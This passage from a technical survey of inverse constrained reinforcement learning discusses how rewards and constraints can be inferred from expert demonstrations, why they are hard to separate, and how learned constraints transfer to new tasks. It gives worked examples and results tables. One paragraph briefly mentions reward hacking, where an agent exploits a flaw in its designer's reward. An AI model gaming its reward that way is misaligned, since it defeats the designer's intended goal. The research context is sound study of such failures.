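If the threshold is then reset to the expert's expected total of the new cost c + g, the expert's policy is still optimal. Any policy's expected total of r + λg equals its expected total of r − λc plus λ times its expected total of c + g. No policy has a higher total of r − λc than the expert, and no permitted policy has a higher new cost, because the expert's new cost is the threshold. So no permitted policy has a higher total of r + λg than the expert. The proof also works with an entropy bonus added to the total of r − λc.

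For the driver with two roads, λ was 2. Let g be 1 on the motorway and 0 on the back road. The motorway's reward rises from 7 to 9 and its energy use from 4 to 5, while the back road keeps its reward of 3 and its energy use of 2. The new threshold is 3.5. The driver should still toss a fair coin before each trip, even though the reward, energy use and threshold have all changed.

Larger changes can remove the constraint or the reward. All three explanations below predict that the agent in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example chooses a₂ exactly 75 per cent of the time.

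| Explanation | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | a₂ at most 75% of the time |
| Reward only | 0 | 1.10 | None |
| Constraint only | 0 | 0 | a₁ at most 25% of the time |

In the last row, the agent has no preference between the actions and would split its choices evenly without a rule, but a rule restricts a₁, whereas the original rule restricted a₂. An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which action the rule restricts.

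With a hard constraint, the equivalence is only approximate, because no finite penalty reduces a probability to zero. In practice, a moderate penalty is hard to distinguish from a constraint. In the three-route example, suppose no rule exists but route A has a reward of −5 instead of 3. The maximum-entropy model then predicts route B with probability 0.7306, compared with 0.7311 if a rule forbids A. With the penalty, the driver would take A about once in 1,500 trips, so a log of 100 trips without A is only 7 per cent more probable under the rule.

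Whether this ambiguity is harmful depends on how the learner will be used. Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended application. For a learner that only has to copy the driver on the same map, the rule and the penalty work equally well. But if a new road surface raises the reward of route A by 8, a driver with the penalty takes A on two trips out of three, while a driver who obeys the rule still never takes it. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to past decisions may fail when a government uses it to predict the effects of a new policy.

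### What a known reward settles

If the observer knows both r and r − λc, subtracting one from the other gives λc. Potential shaping still makes this difference uncertain, but the uncertainty does not matter in the original environment. Shaping changes the expected total cost of every policy by the same amount. It also changes the threshold by that amount, because the observer sets the threshold to the expert's own cost, so the same policies remain permitted. The unknown scale of c does not matter either, because only the size of the cost relative to the threshold determines which policies are permitted.

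So an observer who knows the reward can identify the safe set (the policies that satisfy every constraint) if the observer also knows the expert's policy exactly, the expert fits the maximum-entropy model, and a single soft constraint restricts the expert's behaviour. In the two-action example, an observer who knows that the rewards are 0 and 2 and sees a₂ chosen 75 per cent of the time can infer that the constraint limits a₂ to 75 per cent of choices. Relaxing these ideal conditions brings back some of the ambiguity.

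A constraint that never affects the expert's choices has λ = 0 and can't be inferred from the demonstrations. For example, if a driver has a limit of 10 units of energy but never wants to use more than 4, watching the driver won't reveal the limit. Constraints that bind at the same time are also hard to tell apart, because the demonstrations reveal only the sum of their costs, each multiplied by its own λ. If a driver has limits on both energy and tolls, a learner that knows only this sum could save on tolls, exceed the energy limit and still appear to comply.

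The location of a cost is uncertain too. Suppose route A follows a side street and then crosses a bridge, and the driver avoids it because the bridge is closed. A rule against the side street fits the log as well as a rule against the bridge, and on the original map both rules permit the same trips. If the city then builds a second street to the bridge, only the rule against the bridge still forbids every trip across it.

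Hard constraints leave the largest gaps, because an expert avoiding a place is evidence of a constraint only if the expert would otherwise have gone there. Liu and colleagues give the example of an expert who detours around the middle row of a grid. A constraint on the middle row explains the detour. Constraints that also cover cells in the top or bottom row fit the path equally well, but the expert had little reason to visit those cells anyway.

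### Preferring the smallest constraint

Since the data cannot choose among these candidates, ICRL methods need a preference of their own, and most prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. For a set C of forbidden state-action pairs, Liu and colleagues write this preference as

maximise ln P(trajectories that C forbids) − α|C|,

where P is the probability of those trajectories when nothing is forbidden, |C| is the size of the set, and α is the price of making it larger. C must not forbid any demonstration.

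On the earlier map with a fourth, unattractive route D, this preference gives the same answer as Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold. If each forbidden route counts as one element of C, any α above 0.007 makes the method forbid A but not D. But the formula, taken literally, would never return an empty set, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The stopping threshold avoids this because it also applies to the first constraint.

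Counting forbidden pairs makes no sense in continuous spaces, but the sparsity term of Anwar and colleagues serves a similar purpose there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour saw a comparable effect when they learned rewards instead of constraints. They tried two ways of limiting the size of the reward weights, and the one that favours sparse solutions produced rewards much closer to the true one. The true reward was zero in all but two cells of their grid, so favouring sparse rewards was bound to help.

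These preferences do not make the smallest constraint more likely to be the true one. Route D may be forbidden even though the smallest constraint allows it. That error is harmless while D is unattractive, but if D later becomes the fastest route, a learner with the smaller constraint will take it.

Subramanian and colleagues favour caution instead. Their method takes a confidence level from the user and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trajectory, a neural network outputs a probability distribution over how feasible the trajectory is. At 90 per cent confidence, the learner uses an estimate low enough that the true feasibility should exceed it nine times out of ten. With few demonstrations, the distribution is wide, so the constraint is strict. More demonstrations narrow the distribution and let the learner relax the constraint.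 A user whose policy earns too little reward can therefore tell that it may be worth collecting more data. The guarantee depends on how well the network's distribution describes the real uncertainty.

### When the constraint is known and the reward is not

If a reward and a constraint are hard to separate, one could equally fix the constraint and learn the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied this reverse problem, constrained IRL, and found that fixing the constraint leaves more of the reward undetermined than one might expect.

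In the two-action example, suppose the observer knows that a₂ is capped at 75 per cent and sees the agent reach the cap. If a₁ has a reward of 0, any reward of 1.10 or more for a₂ explains this behaviour. The true value is 2, but 20 would fit equally well. Similarly, a driver who always travels at exactly the speed limit might want to go slightly faster or twice as fast.

They prove the general version of this result. Without active constraints, the maximum-entropy model identifies the reward up to potential shaping. Each active constraint adds another direction of uncertainty, because adding any positive multiple of its cost to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Knowing the reward determines how heavily the expert weighs each unit of cost.

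This extra uncertainty matters when someone wants to reuse the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learned reward is guaranteed to give the right policy under every threshold and every small change in the dynamics only if it equals the expert's reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment can ensure this if the reward is restricted to suitable features, but not if the learner may choose any reward function.

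They tested these results on a grid of 36 cells, where two cells had a reward of 0.5 and the rest had none. The agent could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The learner received the expert's exact behaviour, so the tests involved no sampling error. One version of the learner was given the constraints and another ignored them. Each could assign rewards either to the 20 edge cells, which were enough to represent the true reward, or to all 36. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible average reward per step, including the entropy bonus.

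| Constraints during learning | Cells that can have rewards | Loss with limits in place | Loss with limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Known | 36 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ignored | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner that ignored the constraints and could use all 36 cells did well while the constraints were in place, because it could build the penalty for the restricted areas into its reward. When the constraints were removed, the penalty remained in its reward, and this learner had the largest loss. The theory predicts this for a learner that finds r − λc and treats it as r. The second row is more encouraging, because the loss was tiny even though the conditions for identifying the reward did not hold. A reward that is not fully identified may therefore still be good enough to use.

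### Practical reasons

Besides identifiability, another reason to fix the reward is that for many tasks a plausible reward is easy to write down but the constraints are not. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of driving that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might have a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine that limits acceleration to 4 m/s². A simple objective such as minimising travel time or energy use can serve for every car, but the limits differ between cars and roads, so it is natural to write the objective by hand and learn the limits from data.

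Fixing the reward also makes training easier. ICRL already trains a policy, a multiplier and a cost function together, which is not always stable, and learning the reward would add a fourth component. The reward and the cost would also be learned from the same evidence. If the learner takes route A more often than the expert does, training can correct this by lowering the reward for A or by raising its cost. Under the usual training objective, the gradient for the cost is −λ times the gradient for the reward. If training adjusts both at once, how the correction is split between them depends on the starting values and step sizes, which are unrelated to the expert.

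Liu and colleagues warn that inferring the reward and the constraints together can make the problem much more complex and ambiguous, and describe this approach as relatively unexplored. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), however, argues that learning both gives simpler rewards that explain expert behaviour better, and proposes a method for experts who share constraints but have different preferences.

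## When the assumed reward is wrong or only partly known

A nominal reward is misspecified if it predicts different behaviour from the reward the expert is maximising. Changes to the reward that never affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, are harmless. A misspecified reward can make the learner miss a real constraint or infer one that doesn't exist.

### Missed and false constraints

In the three-route example, suppose a rule forbids route A, but the observer wrongly believes that A's reward is −3 instead of 3. Under this reward, an unconstrained driver would take A only about once in 200 trips, so its absence from the log is unsurprising. Forbidding A raises the log-likelihood per demonstration by only about 0.005, compared with 1.09 under the correct reward, so a greedy search with a threshold of 0.1 rejects the rule. A longer log would not help, because the threshold applies to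 the gain per demonstration. If someone later corrects the reward without repeating the search, the learner will take the forbidden route on two trips out of three.

Now suppose that no rule exists and A's true reward is −1, but the observer believes it is 3. The driver takes A on 3.5 per cent of trips, so a log of 20 trips omits it about 49 per cent of the time. When it does, the apparent gain from forbidding A is 1.09 per demonstration, and the log seems about three billion times more probable with the rule than without it. With the correct reward, the gain would be 0.036, too little to pass the threshold. More data helps in this case, because a log of 100 trips omits A less than 3 per cent of the time, and a single trip along A disproves the rule.

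The observer cannot detect either mistake from the log, because the driver made no trips along A and both models predict B and C in the observed ratio of 73 to 27. An error in the reward of a route that the driver does use is easier to notice. If the observer thought that B had a reward of 4 instead of 2, the model would predict B on 95 per cent of trips even with A forbidden. No further rule could correct this, since both B and C appear in the log.

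A learned constraint can also make up for a faulty reward. Anwar and colleagues propose using one to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designer gave it. The false rule against A similarly cancels the inflated reward, so the learner ends up driving almost exactly as the driver does. But this only works while conditions stay the same, because the rule will still forbid A if A's true reward rises.

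### An experiment with slightly wrong objectives

Few experiments vary the assumed reward and hold everything else fixed. The clearest comes from robotics, where engineers usually describe a task by an objective to minimise, such as path length or effort. They call this objective a cost. It is a reward with the sign reversed and is unrelated to the constraint cost c.

In *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) warn that a wrong objective supplied by the user can lead to wrong constraints. They tested this on a simulated object that moves across a plane and has to avoid rectangular obstacles, using eight scenarios with one to three obstacles and two to six demonstrations each. The objective was a weighted sum of the object's squared position, velocity and acceleration along each axis. The four weights on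 position and velocity added up to 1.

The demonstrations were optimal for the true weights, but the researchers gave the constraint learner slightly different ones, raising the weight on one position coordinate and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount. A run counted as converged if the solver found a feasible solution within ten minutes. In the table, precision is the share of the inferred obstacle area that is forbidden, so false constraints lower it. Recall is the share of the true obstacle area that the method found, so missed constraints lower it.

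| Shift in the two weights | Scenarios converged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| −0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| −0.001 | 4 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| None | 8 of 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| +0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| +0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| +0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| +0.020 | 1 of 8 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

A shift of 0.005 is only 2 per cent of the average weight, yet it stopped the method from converging in five of the eight scenarios. The recall figures all lie close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the method found either almost all of the obstacles in a scenario or none of them. This abrupt failure may be specific to methods that look for obstacles that make the demonstrations exactly optimal. Maximum-entropy methods allow for imperfect behaviour and might degrade more gradually, but this experiment did not include them.

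A similar result holds for IRL, where the learner assumes a model of human behaviour and infers the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error consistently shrank as the model got closer to real human behaviour. The table above shows roughly the same trend, so a better estimate of the objective is useful even if imperfect.

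### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

A learner can infer some parameters of the objective along with the constraint, instead of guessing them. Most methods that do this use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold for any locally optimal trajectory, meaning one that no small permitted change would improve.

Let ξ be a trajectory and J(ξ) the objective to minimise. The constraint is g(ξ) ≤ 0, and the equation h(ξ) = 0 expresses the dynamics, which determine how each state follows from the one before. If ξ is locally optimal, then under mild technical conditions there are multipliers λ and ν for which all of the following hold:

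1. g(ξ) ≤ 0 and h(ξ) = 0, so the trajectory is permitted and physically possible.
2. λ ≥ 0, so the constraint can only push the trajectory away from the forbidden side.
3. λg(ξ) = 0, so λ is zero unless the trajectory touches the boundary of the constraint.
4. ∇J(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ) + ν∇h(ξ) = 0, so to first order no small change that respects the constraint and the dynamics would lower the objective.

A planner knows J and g and looks for ξ. A constraint learner sees ξ and looks for a g that satisfies the conditions.

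For example, suppose a driver prefers to travel at speed a and chooses the actual speed v to minimise (v − a)², subject to an unknown limit v ≤ θ. An observer sees the driver hold a steady 100 km/h. Condition 4 becomes 2(100 − a) + λ = 0, so λ = 2(a − 100). If the observer knows that a is 130, then λ is 60. Since λ is not zero, the limit must be exactly 100 km/h by condition 3.

The observer doesn't need to know a precisely to infer the limit. If a is between 110 and 150, λ is at least 20 and the limit must be 100. But if a could be as low as 100, λ could be zero, and the driver may simply like driving at 100. Any limit of 100 or more would then fit.

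Papadimitriou and Li (2023) prove in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* that a learner can recover linear constraints from enough independent states without using the objective, if it already knows how many constraints there are and which states touch each one. In a plane, for example, two different points on a straight wall determine the wall. The learner needs the objective to work out which points touch a wall and which are just part of the expert's preferred route.

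In the realistic case where the points of contact are unknown, Papadimitriou and Li search for the constraints and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. They fix a quadratic objective in advance and do not address uncertainty about it. Other KKT methods, including *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021), also fix the objective. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the sum of squared distances between consecutive states, which favors short, smooth paths.

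### Solving for the objective and the constraint together

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes the objective is known. Its method generates trajectories that would have scored better than the demonstration and labels them unsafe, because an optimal expert would otherwise have taken one of them. If the objective is wrong, some of these trajectories may be safe, and the method will infer a false constraint.

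Two years later, the same researchers wrote that a learner rarely knows the objective exactly. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) replaced the generated trajectories with the KKT conditions. The objective now has unknown parameters γ, such as the weights on different kinds of movement, and the constraint has unknown parameters θ, such as the positions of an obstacle's sides. The learner writes out the KKT conditions for each demonstration, with γ, θ and the multipliers as unknowns, then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions across all demonstrations at once.

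This search can be exact if the objective is a weighted sum of known terms and the obstacles are boxes whose sides face known directions. The gradient of the objective is then linear in the weights, and the gradient of the constraint does not depend on where the sides are. At each point, either the multiplier is zero or the trajectory touches the boundary, and to avoid a box the trajectory has to be beyond at least one of its sides. The method represents each of these choices by a variable that is 0 or 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general solvers exist.

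Usually many combinations of γ and θ satisfy the conditions, and Chou and colleagues do not have to pick one. To classify a point, they add the assumption that it is safe and run the solver again. If no solution exists, the point is unsafe under every objective and constraint that could explain the demonstrations. They can show that a point is safe in the same way, by assuming that it is unsafe. If solutions exist under both assumptions, the method returns "unsure".

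The "safe" and "unsafe" labels are provably always correct if the demonstrations are locally optimal and the true constraint belongs to the assumed family. If the objective is uncertain, the assumed range of objectives must also contain the true one. The uncertainty then leads the learner to label more points "unsure" instead of inferring wrong constraints. For the driver with a preferred speed between 100 and 150, it would label every speed above 100 "unsure".

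How much an uncertain objective hinders constraint learning depends on what behaviour it could produce, not on how many parameters it has. Chou and colleagues show this with a box-shaped obstacle and two ranges of objectives. The first range has two weights, on horizontal and vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The method could not classify any points in this case, because negative weights describe someone who wants the longest possible path, and the demonstrations are locally optimal for that person even without an obstacle. The second range has 20 weights, on various powers of the same movements, each between 0.001 and 5. Every objective in this range penalises movement, and the method recovered the obstacle exactly.

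The two-weight range also allows both weights to be zero. Like any constant reward, the resulting zero reward would explain every trajectory without a constraint. A learner therefore needs to rule out this case, for example by setting a positive minimum for each weight or fixing their sum at a positive value.

Chou and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that carries a payload between buildings. The learner had to recover 23 constraint parameters from six demonstrations, describing the buildings and limits on tilt, rotation speed and control effort. The true objective gave six kinds of movement a weight of 1 each, but the learner knew only that each weight lay between 0.01 and 3. Solving the program took 19.4 seconds on a laptop. An earlier method based on sampled trajectories, which received the exact objective, did about as well on the simpler limits but struggled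 to identify the unsafe regions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertain weights, because sampling trajectories is itself difficult for a quadrotor.

### Learning the objective away from the constraint

The observer of the driver at 100 km/h has another way to find the preferred speed, which is to watch the same driver on a road without a limit. Chaubey and colleagues use this idea within each demonstration. An obstacle may change the whole route, but away from the obstacle each short stretch is still the best way to get from its own start to its own end. Those stretches reveal the objective. Their method has three steps:

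1. Divide each demonstration into overlapping segments of three points. For each segment, estimate the weights that best satisfy the KKT conditions if the unknown constraints are ignored. Near an obstacle these estimates should look unusual, so a statistical outlier test marks such segments as affected by a constraint.
2. Discard the marked segments and fit a single set of weights to all the others, across all demonstrations.
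3. Fix these weights and solve a mixed-integer program for the obstacles.

This procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly in the eight simulated scenarios. It converged in all eight, and precision and recall were the same as with the true weights. The conditions were ideal because the demonstrations contained no errors and came from exactly the type of objective the method assumes.

The researchers also guided a real robot arm by hand as it tipped a ball from a cup into a bucket. Human movements are not quite optimal even in open space, so the outlier test marked many segments that no constraint had affected. Enough unaffected segments remained for the method to learn the weights and find the constraint, partly because the researchers gave several demonstrations. Chaubey and colleagues still list sensitivity to imperfect demonstrations as one of the method's main limitations.

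The approach also assumes that the expert has the same preferences everywhere. It can learn how a driver trades speed against effort on open road and use that to predict what the driver would do near an obstacle. But if the driver dislikes something found only on route A, the method can't learn this from the rest of the log and will probably mistake the dislike for a constraint.

### What these methods need in return

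Both KKT methods need the dynamics as explicit equations, whereas many ICRL methods need only a simulator. With the KKT methods, the user must also choose the form of the objective and the constraint. Chou and colleagues' method can add boxes until a solution exists, so the number of obstacles need not be known in advance, but the optimization program grows with every demonstration.

Local optimality is a weaker assumption than global optimality, so the learner can infer less from the demonstrations. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, two demonstrations pass around a box. If they are the best possible routes, every shorter route must be blocked, and the learner can mark part of the box as unsafe. If they are only locally optimal, an obstacle as thin as a line could explain them, and the learner cannot be sure that any area is unsafe. Assuming global optimality is riskier, though, because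 if the expert overlooked a better route, the learner would forbid it.

People may not be even locally optimal. Chou and colleagues handle this by minimising the violation of conditions 3 and 4 instead of requiring them to hold exactly, but they then can't guarantee that the labels are correct. This version correctly learned 15 constraint parameters for a robot bartender from five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. However, the test assumed that the objective, the length of the path of the arm's joints, was known.

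### Counterfactual KKT and learned rewards

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need for known dynamics. Its method, Counterfactual KKT, trains one neural network to predict the next state from the expert's recorded transitions and another to represent the constraint. The constraint network is trained to approximately satisfy the KKT conditions on the expert's transitions and to mark as unsafe any behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's.

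To find such behaviour, the method takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, makes 64 versions with randomly changed actions and predicts their outcomes with the learned dynamics. It keeps the versions with a higher total reward than the expert's actions, counting an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. Zhang and colleagues prove that each kept version must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. With learned dynamics and estimates of later reward, at least 92 per cent of the kept versions contained a real violation on each of five simulated robot tasks.

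Both signals depend on the reward, which the main method assumes is known and differentiable. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a neural network. One version learns only to predict the reward's values, while the other also learns to match its gradient, the rate at which the reward changes with the state and action. Condition 4 uses the gradient, and a model can predict values well but get the gradient badly wrong. For instance, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a reward changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

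The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step episode broke the hidden limit, averaged over ten random seeds. ICSDICE is an earlier ICRL method that learns from fixed data, including behaviour that may be unsafe.

| Robot and hidden limit | True reward | Learned values | Learned values and gradients | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 87.5 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 82.3 |
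| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 | 110.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 | 170.1 |

With learned values alone, violations were roughly two to six times as frequent as with the true reward, and on two tasks they exceeded those of ICSDICE. Matching the gradients reduced violations on every task. Compared with using the true reward, the results were then about as good on HalfCheetah and on the Ant with a speed limit, but the Ant with limited joint speeds still had more than four times as many violations. Results often varied widely between seeds. On HalfCheetah with the true reward, for example, the standard deviation was almost as large as the mean.

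Both networks learned from the true reward's values rather than inferring the reward from the expert's behaviour. The better one also needed the reward's true gradients, which are normally available only to someone who has the formula. A learner that can record an expert's rewards but doesn't have the formula could normally train only the values-only network, which did worse on safety in all five tasks.

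## Learning one corrected reward instead of a separate constraint

The methods described so far keep the reward and the constraint separate. But a constrained expert behaves as if maximising r − λc, so a learner that only has to reproduce the expert's behaviour could estimate that single quantity, called a corrected reward. In the three-route example, giving route A a corrected reward of −5, instead of the nominal 3, keeps the driver off A almost as reliably as a rule does.

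Ordinary IRL estimates all of r − λc from demonstrations and needs no task reward. Reward correction takes the task reward as given and learns only the term to add to it, which is −8 for route A. The two main studies of the idea both use reward correction, so they simplify ICRL but still need a known task reward.

### Merging the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the three nested problems of ICRL. They write them as

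max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where J(π, f) is the expected total of f under the policy π. The cost and the multiplier make the expert look as good as possible compared with the learner, while the learner's policy tries to close the gap.

The cost and the multiplier appear only as a product. A cost of 1 on route A with a multiplier of 8 has the same effect as a cost of 8 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner can make the cost as large as it likes, it can therefore drop λ and solve

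max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent if the permitted cost functions form a convex cone, which here means that any permitted cost function multiplied by a non-negative number is also permitted. The classifier of Anwar and colleagues does not meet this condition because its cost, 1 − ζ, can never exceed 1, but a network with unbounded outputs does. Some theoretical guarantees no longer hold when costs are unbounded, but those guarantees often don't apply to large neural networks anyway.

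What remains is an IRL problem in which part of the reward is fixed. The learner repeats three steps:

1. Act in the environment with the current policy and record the task rewards.
2. Improve the policy on r − c, with no constraint to satisfy.
3. Raise the cost of behaviour that is more common in the learner than in the expert, and lower the cost of behaviour that is more common in the expert.

The first two steps use the task reward. The blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* therefore presents the method as a way to infer constraints when the reward is known.

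Hugessen and colleagues tried two versions. The basic one clips the cost to a fixed positive range, which breaks the convex-cone condition, and rescales the rewards so that the necessary costs should still fit within the range. The fuller version makes three changes:

- It replaces clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's own behaviour.
- It trains separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because the cost function changes during training and the reward does not.
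- It periodically resets the last layer of some networks, so that what they learned before the cost took shape does not hold them back.

The squared-cost penalty is based on the assumption that safe demonstrations should have zero cost. This suits hard constraints, but an expert under a soft constraint may incur some cost in every demonstration.

### Results on simulated robots

The researchers tested both versions on five simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant, where the hidden rule was usually a limit on horizontal position. They trained each version for 5 million steps with five random seeds. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the reward earned before the first violation. They then compared the results with another group's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method.

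Averaged over the five tasks, the basic version had fewer violations than the older method and usually earned more reward, though the reward difference was not always statistically significant. The fuller version did significantly better on reward by all four summary statistics and on violations by three of the four. Most of its advantage over the basic version came from the squared-cost penalty. Separate networks and resets helped slightly when combined, but neither helped alone.

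Earlier work had suggested that methods with an explicit multiplier are more robust to flawed demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues therefore repeated the HalfCheetah test with data in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the expert's trajectories broke the rule. Their method and the older one both kept violations near zero. Their method earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only when 20 per cent of the trajectories broke the rule.

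The two methods also trained their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms, so these results do not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the older method with the algorithm they used for their own, it performed worse than the published implementation. Results also varied widely between seeds. The researchers conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is always better. Their method was also easier to set up, since they tuned only the cost function's learning rate for each task.

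### How many samples each approach needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches theoretically. They define inverse reward correction as the search for a term Δr that makes the expert's policy optimal for r + Δr. Since many such terms exist, they ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set of them to accuracy κ.

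They assume that the learner can query any state and action and receive a random next state and an expert action, which is much more than a fixed set of recordings provides. The table gives the upper bounds for n states, k actions and rewards between 0 and R, omitting logarithmic terms.

| Approach | Uses the task reward | Upper bound on samples |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | No | γ²R²nk / ((1 − γ)⁴κ²) |
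| Inverse reward correction | Yes | 4γ²R²nk / ((1 − γ)⁴κ²) |
| ICRL | Yes | γ²σ²nk / ((1 − γ)⁶κ²) |

The bound for ICRL has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7, 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute this factor to ICRL's need to estimate how much each action would earn, since an action should be given a cost only if it would earn more than the expert's behaviour. The quantity σ grows when some action earns almost as much as the expert's, because it is then hard to tell which earns more. Reward correction only has to make the expert's actions the best ones under the corrected reward.

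These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that ICRL always needs more samples. Also, κ is the accuracy of the corrections in one bound and of the costs in the other. Using the task reward does not lower the bound for reward correction, which is four times the bound for ordinary IRL, but it lets the learner later add the correction to a different task reward.

### A new task with the old penalty

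Suppose a new task adds 10 to the reward of route A. The corrected reward for A rises from −5 to 5, while the other two routes stay at 2 and 1. Under the maximum-entropy model, the learner takes A on almost every trip, unless it has a rule against A.

| Route | New task reward | Corrected reward | Share with corrected reward | Share with a rule against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 5 | 93.6% | 0% |
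| B | 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 26.9% |

A constrained learner would raise the multiplier until it stopped taking A. A corrected reward contains the multiplier from the old task, which stays fixed when the task changes.

The change can be much smaller than this. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid two cells wide and five cells high, with γ = 0.7. It starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching the other end of the same column. A forbidden cell blocks the direct path, so the expert detours through the other column. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell explains the detour, because at the cell where the paths divide, the direct path has a value of −3 + 4.9 = 1.9 and the detour has a value of 2.4.

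They then double the reward for reaching the goal and make movement unreliable in four cells. The direct path is now worth 6.8 and the detour only about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have caused this on its own, since the detour would then have been worth 4.8. The agent would switch to the direct path once the reward for reaching the goal was slightly more than 12.

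Yue and colleagues prove a general version of this result for hard constraints. A correction fails if the new rewards and dynamics raise the value of a forbidden action, relative to every permitted one, by more than the margin the correction left. A penalty above R/(1 − γ) would prevent this if rewards lie between 0 and R and a safe alternative always exists, because no agent would then gain by entering a forbidden state. On the grid with a goal reward of 20, a penalty of 67 would be enough. But the demonstrations fit a penalty of 3 just as well, so they give the learner no reason to choose 67.

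### Which guarantees a learned constraint keeps

Yue and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a hard constraint learned by ICRL carries over to a new environment. Their guarantee covers state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both the old and new environments. They argue that the learned cost of these pairs is positive, and that with a threshold of zero, no increase in reward can make up for a positive cost.

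This guarantee does not cover forbidden places that were unattractive in the old environment. The argument also relies on the learned cost falling on the forbidden step itself. The definition of a feasible cost only requires the forbidden step to lead to a higher total cost, so the cost may come later on the same path. For example, if the side street before the bridge on route A is closed, a cost on the bridge explains the driver's detour as well as a cost on the street does. If the city then builds another exit from the side street, the cost on the bridge no longer keeps the driver off the street. The guarantee is therefore more reliable when only the task changes than when the map changes too.

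A learner can always be safe by forbidding everything the expert did not do, but it may then earn much less reward than it could. Yue and colleagues bound this loss for a learner with an entropy bonus, assuming that the true constraint stays the same and that every policy visits each permitted state with some minimum frequency. The bound grows with the difference between the old and new dynamics, the error in the learned cost, and the loss the new reward would cause under the old dynamics. It shows which changes matter but is often too loose to give useful numbers. With γ = 0.9, penalised rewards between −1 and 1, and an entropy weight of 0.1, the term for the loss from the new reward contains a factor of e²⁰⁰.

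Experiments compared both approaches on four 7-by-7 grids with hard constraints. In the original environments, reaching the goal earned 1 and the agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time. In the new ones, reaching the goal earned 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four grids, and the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time. Reward correction learned faster in the original environments, but in the new ones it led to policies that entered forbidden cells. With the constraints learned by ICRL, violations fell to zero in all four new environments, and the rewards approached the expert's.

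A test on HalfCheetah made a smaller change, multiplying all rewards by 1.1 and adding noise to the robot's observations. Reward correction again learned faster at first but violated the constraint after the change, while the learned cost function transferred better. Both experiments used only three random seeds, and the large increases in the goal reward on the grids were bound to favour an explicit constraint.

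ICRL has a smaller advantage for soft constraints. Yue and colleagues show that changes in reward, dynamics and the expert's policy can all alter how a reward correction balances one action against another. A change in reward does not directly affect a policy's expected cost, so a learned cost function is sensitive only to the other two. They raised the goal reward on one grid without changing the dynamics. Reward correction stayed within the soft limit for goal rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, but exceeded it at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The learned cost function stayed within the limit at every value.

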